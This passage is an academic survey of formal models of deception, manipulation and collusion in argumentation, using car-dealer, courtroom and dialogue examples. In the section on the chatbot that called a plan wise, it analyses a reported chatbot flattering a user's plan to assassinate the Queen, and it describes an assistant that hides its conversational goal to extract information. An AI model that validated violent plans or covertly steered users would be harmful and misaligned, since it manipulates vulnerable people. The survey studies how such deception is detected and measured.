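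In their example, a dealer wants to sell a BMW that he believes is unsafe. The buyer asks whether it is safe, and the dealer knows that the buyer will want any safe car. The dealer tests each possible answer by adding it to his model of the buyer's beliefs and working out what follows. "It is not safe" does not lead to a sale, but "It is safe", combined with the buyer's rule about wanting safe cars, implies that the buyer should buy the BMW.

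This simulation assumes that the buyer believes the answer. If the buyer may doubt it, the dealer estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the buyer's trust in him (α), his skill at reading that trust (β), and his confidence in his model of the buyer (γ). A reckless dealer lies if the product is at least 0.25. A cautious dealer lies only if it is at least 0.75, and otherwise answers honestly. A credulous buyer believes an answer if α is at least 0.25, and a sceptical buyer only if α is at least 0.75.

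In the BMW example all three numbers are 0.8, so the dealer estimates his chance of success at about 0.51. He lies because he is reckless. The buyer is sceptical but still believes him, because a trust of 0.8 is enough. A cautious dealer with the same numbers would have told the truth.

Because the dealer's estimate of the buyer's trust is a product of numbers no larger than 1, it cannot exceed any of them, so he may underestimate that trust but can never overestimate it. If his estimate reaches 0.75, the buyer's trust must be at least 0.75 too, and even a sceptic will believe him, so a cautious dealer's lies never fail. A lie fails only when a reckless dealer tells it to a sceptic whose trust is below 0.75. Real liars often get caught because they overestimate how much people trust them, and the model cannot represent this mistake.

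### True statements that deceive

The dealer in this example lies, but Sarkadi and colleagues point out that with different beliefs he could deceive by telling the truth. Suppose the car has new tyres, and the buyer thinks new tyres show that the previous owner looked after it. The dealer knows that the owner neglected the car and fitted the tyres only to sell it. The dealer can run the same simulation and find that the true statement "it has new tyres" produces the false belief he wants. He must reject the buyer's inference, or he would believe its conclusion too.

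Sakama would call the dealer's remark credible, and Takahashi and Yokohama would call it honest, because the dealer accepts what he says. Neither judgment depends on the conclusion he expects the buyer to draw.

Sarkadi and colleagues also describe a case in which an honest answer misleads the buyer by accident. Suppose the buyer's trust is only 0.4 and the other two numbers are still 0.8. The dealer's estimate is then about 0.26, so a cautious dealer answers truthfully that the car is not safe. A sceptical buyer does not trust him, concludes that the car is safe, and wants to buy it. They call this "unintended deception", consider it their most significant result, and conclude that scepticism can be harmful.

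That conclusion depends on a rule that a buyer who distrusts an answer must believe its opposite. Most people would remain unsure, and few would suspect a car dealer of lying to lose a sale. If distrust left the buyer with no opinion, the effect would disappear. A credulous buyer whose trust is below 0.25 makes the same mistake, so the effect is not limited to sceptics.

"Unintended deception" also does not fit the definition that Sarkadi and colleagues start from, which requires an intention. The dealer would like the buyer to think the car is safe, but he did not choose his answer for that purpose. He would have been deceiving the buyer if he had foreseen the buyer's distrust and told the truth in order to be disbelieved. Sarkadi and colleagues note that this would require a deeper theory of mind than their dealer has, since he would need to reason about how the buyer sees him.

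### Arguments with strengths and beliefs

Unlike the dealer, who needs only one answer, a manipulator may need a whole conversation in which each remark changes the hearer's beliefs a little. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) tracks the hearer's beliefs through such a conversation. The paper uses "manipulation" to mean intentionally influencing someone's beliefs in a predictable direction, with or without explicit falsehoods.

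They start from a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, which contains a set of arguments, attack and support relations between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. A strength function then raises or lowers each score according to the argument's supporters and attackers.

Brännström and colleagues give each agent its own version of this framework with a set of beliefs attached. The agent may believe or disbelieve each argument, attack and support, or have no belief about it either way. These beliefs affect the strengths as follows:

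- A statement that the agent believes p becomes an extra argument that supports p.
- A statement that the agent disbelieves p becomes an extra argument that attacks p.
- An attack or support that the agent disbelieves disappears from its framework.

A poster on the same work, *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, includes a small numerical example, applied here to a car. The claim that a garage has serviced the engine (q) supports the claim that the engine is sound (p), which supports the claim that the car is worth buying (h). The base scores of q, p and h are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and each belief statement has a base score of 0.2. Supporters add their full strength and attackers subtract theirs.

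| | q (serviced) | p (sound engine) | h (worth buying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beliefs added | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Buyer, who believes all three | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Seller, who disbelieves q and its support for p | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

For the buyer, h has a strength of 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.4 = 2.0. Without q it would be 1.4, so the seller's lie about the service adds 0.6 to the case for buying the car. These sums exceed 1, but the formal definition keeps strengths between 0 and 1, so a proper strength function would have to scale them down.

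Two rules describe how beliefs change from one step to the next. Under the attack rule, an agent disbelieves q at the next step if it believes p and believes that p attacks q, unless it also believes that something supports q. Under the support rule, an agent believes q at the next step if it believes p and believes that p supports q, unless it also believes that something attacks q. All other beliefs stay the same.

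The exceptions in these rules are too generous. The attack rule reads:

B(p) ∧ B(p → q) ∧ not B(r ⇒ q) ⊃ ¬B(q) at the next step

Here → stands for attack and ⇒ for support. The exception applies if the agent believes that r *would* support q, even if it does not believe r. A buyer who thinks that a repair would count in a car's favour can therefore hear about a crash and still believe that the car is reliable, without having heard of any repair. Brännström and colleagues suggest that a manipulator could introduce an attack on q while withholding an argument r that the hearer would regard as support for q. This strategy fails under the current rule, because the hearer's belief that r would support q already blocks the attack. It works if the exception also requires the agent to believe r.

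### Three conditions for manipulation

In this framework, a speaker is truthful about an argument it believes, lies about one it disbelieves, and bluffs if it has no belief either way. None of these is necessary for manipulation, which has three conditions of its own:

1. *Belief change.* The strength of some argument for the hearer crosses a threshold θ, so that the hearer goes from disbelief to belief or the reverse.
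2. *Intent.* The speaker believes in advance that the hearer will come to hold the new belief.
3. *Concealment.* The speaker uses an argument that bears on the target only through at least one other argument. The hearer believes each link in the chain but does not believe that the speaker's argument attacks or supports the target directly.

Concealment here is not the same as withholding. The speaker says the argument aloud and hides only what it is for.

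### The chatbot that called a plan wise

Brännström and colleagues apply the conditions to a real conversation between a chatbot and a man, which the BBC reported. The man later received a nine-year sentence over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He tells the chatbot that he thinks his purpose is to assassinate the Queen (*purpose*). The chatbot calls this very wise (*wise*). He asks why (*why*), and it answers that it knows he is very well trained (*trained*).

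In the model, *wise* supports *purpose*, *why* attacks *wise*, and *trained* attacks *why*. Every argument has a base score of 0.3, and the threshold is also 0.3. The table shows the strength of *purpose* for the user.

| Step | Move | Strength | What the user believes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User: *purpose* | 0.2 | disbelieves *purpose* and *wise* | user lies |
| 1 | Chatbot: *wise* | 0.2 | believes *wise*, still disbelieves *purpose* | chatbot lies; belief in *wise* changes |
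| 2 | User: *why* | 0.8 | believes *purpose*, *wise* and *why* | user is truthful; belief in *purpose* changes |
| 3 | Chatbot: *trained* | 0.4 | believes *purpose*, *why* and *trained*, disbelieves *wise* | chatbot bluffs, conceals and has intent |
| 4–5 | Both close | 0.8 | believes *purpose*, *wise* and *trained*, disbelieves *why* | successful manipulation about *wise* |

Brännström and colleagues do not show their arithmetic, but a few assumptions reproduce their numbers. Each belief statement has a base score of 0.1, no strength falls below zero, and each attack or support takes effect one step after the user comes to believe it. At step 0, the user's disbelief lowers *purpose* from its base score of 0.3 to 0.2. By step 2 he believes *purpose*, which adds 0.1 to the base score, and *wise* adds 0.4, bringing the total to 0.8. At step 3 his question has reduced *wise* to zero, so *purpose*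 falls to 0.4. The chatbot's answer then counters the question, *wise* regains its strength, and *purpose* returns to 0.8.

Most of the changes in belief follow from the two rules. The user comes to believe *purpose* at step 2 because he believes *wise* and its support for *purpose*. He gives up *wise* at step 3 because *why* attacks it. The last change does not follow from the rules, though the verdict of successful manipulation depends on it. *Trained* makes the user give up *why*, but neither rule restores a belief when its attacker is given up, so he should still disbelieve *wise*. In Dung's frameworks, *trained* would defend *wise* and make it acceptable again. Brännström and colleagues leave defence for future work and simply write the recovered belief into the example.

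The model first classifies the user as lying. He says he thinks his purpose is to kill the Queen, but the model represents him as disbelieving this, which is enough for a lie under its definition. Nothing suggests that he wants to mislead the chatbot, and under the 2010 formula he would not be lying without that intention. The model's definition therefore omits the speaker's intention, although the theory is meant to capture speakers' aims.

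The verdict comes from the way the model records change. It counts the user's belief in *purpose* as changed only if he starts below the threshold. It would be more natural to say that he half believed it and the chatbot strengthened the belief, but then the model would record no change, just as it does not count the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 at the end as a change in his belief in *purpose*. This is a serious limitation in a model of gradual influence, since flattery and encouragement often work on people who are already inclined to agree.

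### Honest persuasion that meets all three conditions

The concealment condition has a different problem, which is that ordinary defence of a claim satisfies it. Suppose a buyer is worried about a car's past crash, and the seller truthfully answers that a garage repaired the damage. If the buyer sees no direct link between the repair and the car's reliability, the seller counts as concealing. The seller also expects the answer to convince the buyer, which counts as intent. If it does, the truthful answer counts as successful manipulation.

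Requiring dishonesty would solve this, but it would also exclude the dealer with the new tyres. A better condition would be that a speaker manipulates only if it aims to give the hearer a belief that it expects the hearer would drop on learning everything the speaker knows. The dealer meets this condition but the honest seller does not.

Intent needs a stricter definition too. In the model, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something if it believes that the hearer will believe it. But people foresee many misunderstandings that they do not want. A doctor may know that a nervous patient will hear "we should run some tests" as a diagnosis of cancer, and say it anyway because the patient needs the tests. The model cannot distinguish this doctor from one who wants to frighten the patient. In *Equilibria in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Dialogues*, Brännström and Kampik (2026) instead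 give agents objectives to raise or lower the strength of particular arguments, which is closer to an intention.

### Hiding a question instead of an argument

A speaker can also aim to influence what the hearer reveals. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves (2023), in *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, model a *goal-hiding dialogue*, in which a software agent wants information that a person is not yet willing to give. The agent talks about other things before asking its real question. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves developed the idea further in a 2025 journal article.

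The framework again has attacks, supports and strengths, but the arguments are now topics, and a topic's strength measures how willing the person is to discuss it. In an example based on how nurses talk to patients, an assistant wants to ask an elderly person about loneliness. It expects the subject to be unwelcome, so it first brings up grandchildren.

The assistant learns how topics are related from what the person says. For example, a remark that the grandchildren rarely visit concerns both grandchildren and loneliness, so the assistant infers a link between the two. If the link is positive, talking about grandchildren makes the person more willing to talk about loneliness.

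The assistant may open a topic only when the willingness score lies between two bounds. The lower bound protects the person from unwelcome questions, and the upper bound limits how far the assistant may promote a topic. Willingness to discuss the real subject must never fall from one step to the next. If willingness cannot reach the lower bound, the dialogue ends without the assistant asking the question.

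Brännström and colleagues call this strategy deceptive, but on Heidenreich's conditions it is deception only if the assistant intends the person to believe something false, such as that they are just making small talk. A nurse who would readily tell a patient who asked where the conversation was heading is being tactful. A fraudster who asks about the grandchildren before asking for bank details could follow the same steps, with the same willingness scores at each step. Brännström and colleagues leave open whether their framework could also detect such cases.

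### Does deception need an intention?

The nurse and the fraudster show why many researchers insist that deception must be intentional. Requiring intention also separates deceit from error. A seller who unknowingly passes on a forged garage invoice gives the buyer the same false belief as the forger would, but it would be wrong to call the seller a deceiver. Heidenreich reports that most philosophers agree, although Adler argues that deception can be unintentional.

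Intention is difficult to establish because nobody can observe it. Brännström and colleagues distinguish the arguments in the transcript, which anyone can read, from the agents' beliefs, which are hidden. In the chatbot example, the chatbot counts as lying about *wise* because they assume that it disbelieved *wise*, and as having intent because they assume that it expected to persuade the user. The method can show that these assumptions imply manipulation, but not that they are true.

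The chatbot could also have said the same words because it approved of whatever the user said. The user's beliefs would have changed in the same way, but the chatbot would not have been manipulating the user, because it expected nothing. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, want to use formal methods to check the behaviour of agents built on language models. To check such an agent for manipulation, they would first need an independent way to find out what it believes, if it believes anything.

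Sarkadi borrows a method from intelligence analysts for choosing between such explanations. Analysts set out rival accounts of what happened and look for the one that best explains the evidence. His proposed framework, DAMAS, would combine this practice with models of interacting agents. Analysts find the work tedious to do by hand, which is one reason to use software. Sarkadi is wary of methods that rely on outward signs such as facial expressions, because research has found them only slightly better than chance at detecting deception.

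Argumentation suits this kind of analysis because each account can be treated as an argument and the evidence against it as an attacker. A single transcript is rarely enough to tell whether the chatbot wanted the man to go ahead or simply agrees with people, but one could also look at its replies to users who say they have given up a violent plan. If it calls that decision very wise too, this attacks the first hypothesis and supports the second.

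Deception can also be measured by its effect, regardless of intention. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) counts a language model's output as deceptive whether it misleads intentionally or inadvertently. It proposes a measure called belief misalignment and compares it with five established measures in four kinds of dialogue. Belief misalignment matched human judgements more closely than the others.

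The choice between the two approaches should depend on the purpose of the judgment. Someone deciding whether to let vulnerable people talk to the chatbot needs to know how it affects their beliefs, but doesn't need a theory of its aims. Accusing a car seller of fraud requires showing intent, because otherwise a seller who unknowingly used a forged invoice would be as guilty as the forger.

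## Rules and computational limits that discourage deception

Intent to deceive is hard to prove, but well-chosen rules can sometimes make the proof unnecessary. If one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, nobody needs to watch the cutter for cheating, because an uneven cut only hurts the cutter. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) gives this as a classic example of mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer wants. Applied to argument, mechanism design looks for rules under which no agent can get a better result by deceiving. Under such rules, the judge needs neither a test for lies nor a model of what each agent knows.

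Rules that remove every incentive to deceive are rare. Governatori and colleagues therefore also study a weaker protection, in which an agent could gain by cheating but working out how would take too much computation.

### Sealed reports to a judge

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies mechanism design to Dung's frameworks. Each agent i has a set A_i of arguments it can put forward. All the agents report to a judge at the same time, and each may report all its arguments or only some. The judge pools the reports, works out the attacks between the reported arguments, and accepts the grounded set. If every agent reports all its arguments, the judge reaches the conclusion that the pooled arguments support.

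These rules are strategy-proof if no agent can ever do better than by reporting everything. Let G(X) be the grounded set of the reported arguments X, and let u_i measure how much agent i likes a result. The condition is that

u_i(G(A_i ∪ R)) ≥ u_i(G(S ∪ R))

for every agent i, every set S that it could report instead, and every combination R of reports from the others. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, in which honesty only has to be the best choice if the other agents also play their equilibrium strategies. Under strategy-proof rules, an agent can be honest without predicting what anyone else will say, so it has no use for an opponent model.

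Rahwan and Larson justify using sealed reports, even though people in a debate answer each other, with the revelation principle, a general theorem of mechanism design. By this principle, if some set of rules leads self-interested agents to a given outcome, then so do rules under which the agents report their private information and have no reason to misreport it. A designer who cannot get an outcome through honest sealed reports therefore cannot get it by adding rules about taking turns.

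Rahwan and Larson's analysis relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the judge sees every attack among the reported arguments, so an agent can neither conceal an attack nor announce a spurious one. The second is that an external verifier can check whether an agent is really in a position to make an argument, and removes agents that make arguments up. Rahwan and Larson compare this to perjury, which discredits all of a witness's evidence. Because the verifier handles invented arguments in the traditional way, by catching the liar, the incentives only have to discourage withholding, which Rahwan and Larson consider more insidious because it is almost impossible to detect.

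### When withholding cannot pay

Whether an agent gains by withholding arguments depends on what it wants. In the 2008 paper, each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever an argument fails. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé say in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (2009) that such preferences are rare in practice. They instead give each agent one *focal argument* that it wants accepted, and its other arguments matter only insofar as they help achieve this.

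One argument directly or indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second in the argument graph. It indirectly defends the other if a path with an even number of arrows connects them in that direction. These paths may run through any agent's arguments. An agent never gains by withholding arguments if none of its own directly or indirectly attacks its focal argument. If every agent meets this condition, the rules are strategy-proof.

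In two example disputes about a car, the seller's focal argument is that the car is reliable (a), and a neighbour says he saw it crash (b, which attacks a).

- In the first dispute, a friend of the seller has mixed up his dates and says that the neighbour was abroad that week (e, which attacks b). The seller knows that the neighbour was at home, because the two of them spoke in the street (f, which attacks e).
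- In the second, the seller has an invoice from a garage that repaired the damage (c, which attacks b). A mechanic says that the chassis is still bent (d, which attacks c).

| Dispute | Seller reports everything | Seller reports only a |
|---|---|---|
| f attacks e, e attacks b, b attacks a | {f, b}, so a is out | {e, a}, so a is in |
| d attacks c, c attacks b, b attacks a | {d, b}, so a is out | {d, b}, so a is out |

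In the first dispute, f is three steps from a. If the seller honestly reports f, the friend's objection fails and the neighbour's testimony against the car becomes credible again, so the seller does better by keeping quiet.

In the second, c is two steps from a, so it can affect a only by removing an attacker. Reporting c achieves nothing here because the mechanic defeats it, but the seller is no worse off for reporting it. If the mechanic had said nothing, the invoice would have won the case. The condition guarantees that honesty won't hurt the seller, but not that it will win.

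The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a is in, the reported arguments contain a complete defence of it, with a reply to each attacker, a reply to each attacker of those replies, and so on. A newly reported argument can break this defence only by attacking a or one of the replies. These are all an even number of steps from a, so the new argument would be an odd number of steps away, which the condition rules out.

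An agent may have no reason to withhold even if it fails the condition. Suppose the seller in the first dispute also has a police record showing that the neighbour saw a different car. The record attacks b directly, and nothing attacks the record, so a is in whether or not the seller mentions f. Rahwan and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also give an exact condition: whenever an agent's focal argument fails under full disclosure, it would also fail no matter what the agent withheld. This does little more than restate the definition of strategy-proofness, and they admit that it is hard to apply.

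For agents that want as many arguments accepted as possible, Rahwan and Larson require that none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly attacks another of its own. They claim that this condition is necessary and sufficient, but they support the claim with a single graph, in which an agent gets one argument accepted by reporting everything and two by withholding one. This shows that withholding can help the agent when the condition is broken, not that it always does. The first car dispute is a counterexample. If the seller reports both f and a, the judge accepts f, and if the seller withholds f, the judge accepts a. The seller gets one argument accepted either way, and no combination of reports from the neighbour and the friend would make withholding better.

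### How often disputes meet the condition

Most of the deceptions in the earlier car examples violate the condition. A seller who knows about a crash holds b, which is one step from a, and a seller who knows that the chassis is bent holds d, which is three steps from a. An agent meets the condition only if it knows nothing that counts against its own case, even in combination with what others know. Sellers, defendants and job applicants usually know something damaging, and those who know nothing damaging have little to hide. Governatori and colleagues conclude that honesty is the best policy only in "very restrictive circumstances".

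The condition is more realistic for witnesses with narrow knowledge. Rahwan and colleagues mention medical experts who can comment only on certain aspects of the forensics in a trial. A pathologist who has one finding and wants the court to accept it has no reason to withhold it. The proof considers each agent separately, so a court could expect this witness to disclose everything even if the parties to the case concealed all they could.

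It is also hard for an agent to tell whether it meets the condition. The seller in the first dispute can see that f is harmful only after learning what the friend and the neighbour intend to say. Rahwan and colleagues point out that an agent need not know every argument that might come up, as long as it knows that no odd path can lead from its arguments to its focal argument. But this still requires knowing a lot about other people's arguments. A seller who cannot rule out such a path might disclose f without seeing the danger, or might say as little as possible to be safe.

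### Removing the verifier

Rahwan and colleagues also consider agents that can make up arguments. They prove that the rules remain strategy-proof if, in addition to the first condition, none of the arguments an agent lacks defends its focal argument, directly or indirectly, because the agent then has nothing useful to invent.

If the invoice did not exist, the second dispute would fail this condition, because the seller could still help a by claiming that a garage had repaired the car. The first dispute fails it too, because the friend's argument e defends a and the seller does not have e. The condition therefore excludes every dispute in which one agent holds an argument that supports another's case.

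Even this understates the problem, because the framework limits a liar to a fixed set of arguments. A real seller could think of a new argument to answer each objection, and the buyer could rarely be sure that no such argument existed. The result mainly shows how much the 2008 theorem depends on its verifier.

Under preferred semantics, the judge may have to choose between several acceptable sets of arguments. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, show that in general no unbiased way of choosing is strategy-proof. They also examine variants of the semantics that always give a single result.

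Another approach is to change what the agents want. *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2016) describes a husband and wife planning a dinner party. He buys meat or fish, she buys red or white wine, and neither knows how much the other values each combination. Meat with red wine is worth 2 to him and 1 to her, fish with white wine is worth 1 to him and 2 to her, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The couple use a dialogue to look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination that neither would want to change alone, and both meat with red wine and fish with white wine qualify.

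Fan and Toni prove that agents in such dialogues tell the truth and disclose what is relevant if their utilities take a specific form, which has to reward something other than the dinner. If the husband cared only about what he ate, he could falsely say that with white wine he would rather have meat than fish. This would rule out the dinner his wife prefers and leave only his favourite. The guarantee is useful if someone can design the agents, or pay them, so that they have the right utilities, but it does not apply to people who already have a stake in the result.

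### Arguing in turns with private arguments

Governatori and colleagues accept that people in a dispute withhold information, and study *strategic argumentation*, in which two players see each other's moves but not each other's remaining arguments. A proponent wants a particular argument accepted, and an opponent wants to prevent this. On each turn, a player adds one or more private arguments to the public framework, and loses if the resulting framework cannot be made to meet the player's aim. Players may not withdraw arguments, and an adjudicator is supposed to reject any that they make up.

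In their main example, a prosecutor accuses a man of murder and says his ID card was found near the scene. The man replies that someone had stolen the card. The prosecutor adds that he was the only person near the scene, and the man answers that he was at a place called facility A. The prosecutor can now reply that nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the card cannot have been stolen. The man would have done better to give an answer that did not mention the facility.

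Governatori and colleagues treat choosing which arguments to withhold as the main skill in the game. They think it harsh to call a player dishonest for presenting an argument while hiding another that defeats it, since the player does not know which arguments would survive if everyone disclosed everything. This defence is reasonable for a lawyer, whose audience expects one-sided advocacy, but less convincing for a used-car seller, who would still be lying by Caminada's definition even if someone else had an argument that rescued the claim.

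### How hard it is to find a good move

On each turn, a player has to find a set of private arguments that puts them ahead for the moment. With n private arguments there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 10 arguments give 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million. Governatori and colleagues ask whether a player can find such a set without trying every combination, and they use standard complexity classes to describe how hard the problem is. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

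| What the proponent needs | Class | The question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is in the grounded set | NP-complete | Is there a move that works? A proposed move is easy to check, but there may be very many to try. |
| It is in at least one preferred set | NP-complete | Is there a move, together with an admissible set containing the argument? |
| It is out in no preferred set | Σ₂-complete | Is there a move after which *every* admissible set fails to defeat the argument? |
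| It is in every preferred set | Σ₃-complete | Is there a move after which *every* admissible set without the argument is part of *some* larger one that contains it? |
| It is in more than half of the preferred sets | NP^PP-complete | Is there a move after which the argument wins a count of the preferred sets? |

Each switch between "some" and "every" adds a layer of search. Computer scientists generally believe that each layer makes the problem harder, although nobody has proved it. They also believe that no method solves every NP-complete problem quickly.

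The proof for the first row turns 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, into a dispute. The puzzle has a list of yes-or-no questions and a list of requirements, each of which is satisfied by any one of three answers. For each question, the proponent has two private arguments, one for "yes" and one for "no", which cancel out if both are played. Under the public rules, the main claim holds if every requirement is satisfied. A winning move is then exactly a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to choose arguments would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

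These results mean that even an honest player may be unable to find the best thing to say. In Sakama's account, a player's motive for dishonesty is having no honest reply. Such a player may be hard to tell apart from one who has an honest reply but has not found it.

### Advocates who take bribes

In many disputes, people argue on behalf of clients. Governatori and colleagues imagine that the accused man bribes the prosecutor not to say that the accused was the only person near the scene. The man then never needs to mention facility A, and his lie about the stolen card goes undiscovered. The omission deceives the prosecutor's client, who believes that the prosecutor made the best available case.

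They call this *collusion*, and distinguish it from *espionage*, in which a player secretly learns the other side's private arguments. Colluding players want the agreed side to win and the game to look normal. A lawyer who fails to use a good argument takes a risk, because a client who knows about the argument may ask about it. To be safe, the colluders need to reach a position in which the losing lawyer has no useful move left.

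One of their examples can be told as a lawsuit over a car. The buyer's lawyer says that the car was unsafe (A). The seller's lawyer replies that it had just passed an inspection (B). The buyer's lawyer says that the inspector skipped the brakes (C), and the seller's lawyer produces a photograph of him testing them (D). D defeats C, so B still defeats A and the seller wins.

Now suppose the buyer bribes the seller's lawyer. The lawyer plays B and also volunteers that the photograph was taken at a different garage, which defeats D before anyone has mentioned it. When the buyer's lawyer plays C, the seller's lawyer truly has no answer.

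A semantics is *resistant* to a form of corruption if arranging and disguising the corruption is computationally harder than playing honestly. The idea comes from research on voting, where some election rules make it hard to work out which false ballot would change the result. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, shows that grounded semantics resists both collusion and espionage. The comparison for collusion is as follows:

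- An honest player has to solve one NP-complete problem per turn. The class for a manageable number of such problems is called Δ₂.
- Colluders must find a whole sequence of moves after which the loser has *no* effective move. This problem is Σ₂-complete, and Σ₂ is generally believed to be harder than Δ₂.

A spy has an even harder task, because knowing the other side's arguments is useful only with a plan that answers every possible reply until the end of the game. This problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Many board games, generalised to boards of any size, are at least this hard. Governatori and colleagues report that the spy's problem is PSPACE-complete for all the main semantics and all the aims they consider, even in frameworks without cycles.

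Preferred semantics resists collusion in the proponent's favour if the proponent needs the argument to be in at least one preferred set, but not if it must be in every preferred set or out in none. In those two cases, honest play is already so hard that collusion is no harder. Resistance therefore depends on whether collusion is harder than honest play, so a semantics can lack resistance even when collusion is hard.

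### What an auditor can catch

Anyone who reads the lawsuit's transcript will find it odd that the seller's lawyer attacked a photograph nobody had mentioned. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, strengthens the model to catch such collusion and shows that all the aims studied in 2016 are resistant in the stronger model.

An auditor enforces standards of play, but a standard is fair only if it never forces an honest player to choose between obeying it and trying to win. Requiring players to use as few arguments as possible is unfair, because a single argument that answers two objections may be easier to refute than two separate answers. Maher's standard requires that a player include no unnecessary arguments, meaning that no part of a move would have achieved the player's aim without the rest. This is fair to honest players, because dropping unnecessary arguments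 never makes a move worse. The bribed lawyer breaks the standard, because the inspection alone was enough to defeat A.

Checking the first standard, that a player must move if a useful move exists, requires access to private arguments. Governatori and colleagues suggest that clients could do the check themselves without showing their arguments to the auditor. But people often hire lawyers because they do not know which of their facts make a good argument, and those clients would be poor auditors.

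No set of fair standards catches all collusion. Suppose the seller's lawyer can answer argument A with either an inspection report or a mechanic's testimony, and the buyer's lawyer has a reply only to the report. An honest lawyer for the seller doesn't know which answer the buyer's lawyer can reply to, and might choose either. A bribed one learns this from the other side and chooses the report. An auditor cannot forbid this choice without also forbidding an honest lawyer from making it.

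Governatori and colleagues present computational difficulty as a safeguard against what audits miss. It provides no protection in this example, because the lawyers have only two options to compare and can choose between them in a short phone call.

One way to rule out thrown games is to make skill irrelevant. *Naive semantics* returns the largest conflict-free sets of arguments and ignores which argument in a conflict attacks the other. For aims that do not involve counting sets, the arguments the players hold determine the winner, as long as both players keep moving while they can. An unexpected result would therefore reveal corruption or incompetence. However, naive semantics has no notion of defence. An argument in conflict with another can never get back into every set, so once someone has mentioned the crash, no invoice for repairs could fully restore the claim that the car is reliable.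 Governatori and colleagues consider naive semantics unsuitable for strategic argumentation because it leaves no room for strategy.

### Small disputes and hard problems

The complexity results describe how difficulty grows in the worst cases as disputes get larger. Most disputes between people involve a handful of arguments. If each side has five and they take turns playing one at a time, they can play them all in at most 14,400 orders (5! × 5!). A computer can check these almost instantly, so computation would be no real obstacle to colluders or a spy. A worst-case result also doesn't show that a typical large dispute is hard. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for experiments on how difficult the problems are in practice.

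Murphy, Black and Luck report in *A Heuristic Strategy for Persuasion* that computing the best strategy for persuading someone quickly becomes impractical as the number of arguments grows. They propose a heuristic, a rule of thumb that avoids the full computation. A dishonest agent could use one too, because it only needs a deception that works on this hearer, not the best possible one. A bribed lawyer, for example, may settle for a game that looks normal to a client who is not checking carefully.

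Resistance might still deter cheats who need certainty, such as colluders who face ruin if anyone notices. It also matters more for software agents with hundreds of arguments on each side than for two lawyers. Small disputes take little computation to analyze, which helps the auditor as well as the cheat. If a lawyer ended a lost case with ten unused arguments, the client can test all 1,024 combinations to see whether any would have changed the result at that point.

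## Whether a hearer can tell deception from an honest change of mind

A hearer in the middle of a dispute usually can't see what a speaker is holding back and has to go by what people have said so far. The most obvious warning sign is a speaker whose statements conflict. If a seller says on Monday that a car has never crashed, and on Tuesday that it is cheap because of the crash, the buyer has good reason to be suspicious, but the seller may have learned about the crash after making the first statement.

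### Flagging contradictions

In the abstract of his 2012 paper on debate games, Sakama says he addresses how a player can detect an opponent's dishonest arguments. Later authors disagree about whether he formalised detection. Arisaka and colleagues find a method in the paper's fifth section and criticise it in detail. Kokusho and Takahashi, in *A Dialogue Model for Untrusted Arguments Based on an Abstract Argumentation Framework*, credit him with a way to point out contradictions, but not lies. The two accounts are compatible if the method is a test for contradictions, but it would then remain an open question how strongly a contradiction indicates deception rather than an honest change of mind.

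As Arisaka and colleagues state the rule, a speaker's argument x counts as deceptive if the speaker has also put forward an argument y such that an odd number of attacks leads from one to the other:

x → … → y or y → … → x

The speaker must have presented both x and y as acceptable, and every argument in the chain of attacks from x to y must have come from the speaker. If the chain is a single attack, nobody can accept both x and y. A chain of two attacks creates no conflict, because x defends y by attacking its attacker. In a chain of three, x defends an argument that attacks y.

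In Sakama's game, the longer chains add nothing to the rule. In his 2013 presentation, each reply claims that the opponent's argument is out and that the player's own argument is in, so players endorse every argument they make. Any chain built entirely from one player's arguments contains an argument that attacks its neighbour, and that pair alone triggers the rule. In effect, the rule flags any player who has made two arguments, one of which attacks the other.

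Longer chains would matter in dialogues where speakers can mention an argument without endorsing it, but in those dialogues the rule can flag an honest speaker. Suppose Alice tells Bob everything she knows about Professor Charlie's laboratory: that Charlie is generous (A) but strict (B), that he gave her an excellent grade for a poor report (C), that some students failed (D) and that he can help with Bob's promotion (P). Alice endorses A, D and P, which fit together because P defeats B. But D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, and the rule flags her because this chain of three attacks leads from D to A.

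This rule also does not match Sakama's own definition of honesty. He defines an honest claim by what the player believes when making it, but the rule compares claims made at different times, and his players revise their beliefs during the debate.

Suppose a seller says a car is reliable because nothing shows it was ever in a crash. The buyer produces an entry from a public register. The seller has no answer and, under the 2013 rules, deletes the belief that relied on there having been no crash. Later the seller argues that the price is fair because the car was in a crash. Both claims are credible when the seller makes them, but the later one undercuts the earlier one, so the seller has contradicted himself.

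The logic-programming versions of the game forbid players to contradict themselves using only their original knowledge. If two of a player's arguments conflict, at least one must therefore use something the opponent said. Honest people also change their minds because of what others tell them.

### A guesser, a killer and a feigned change of mind

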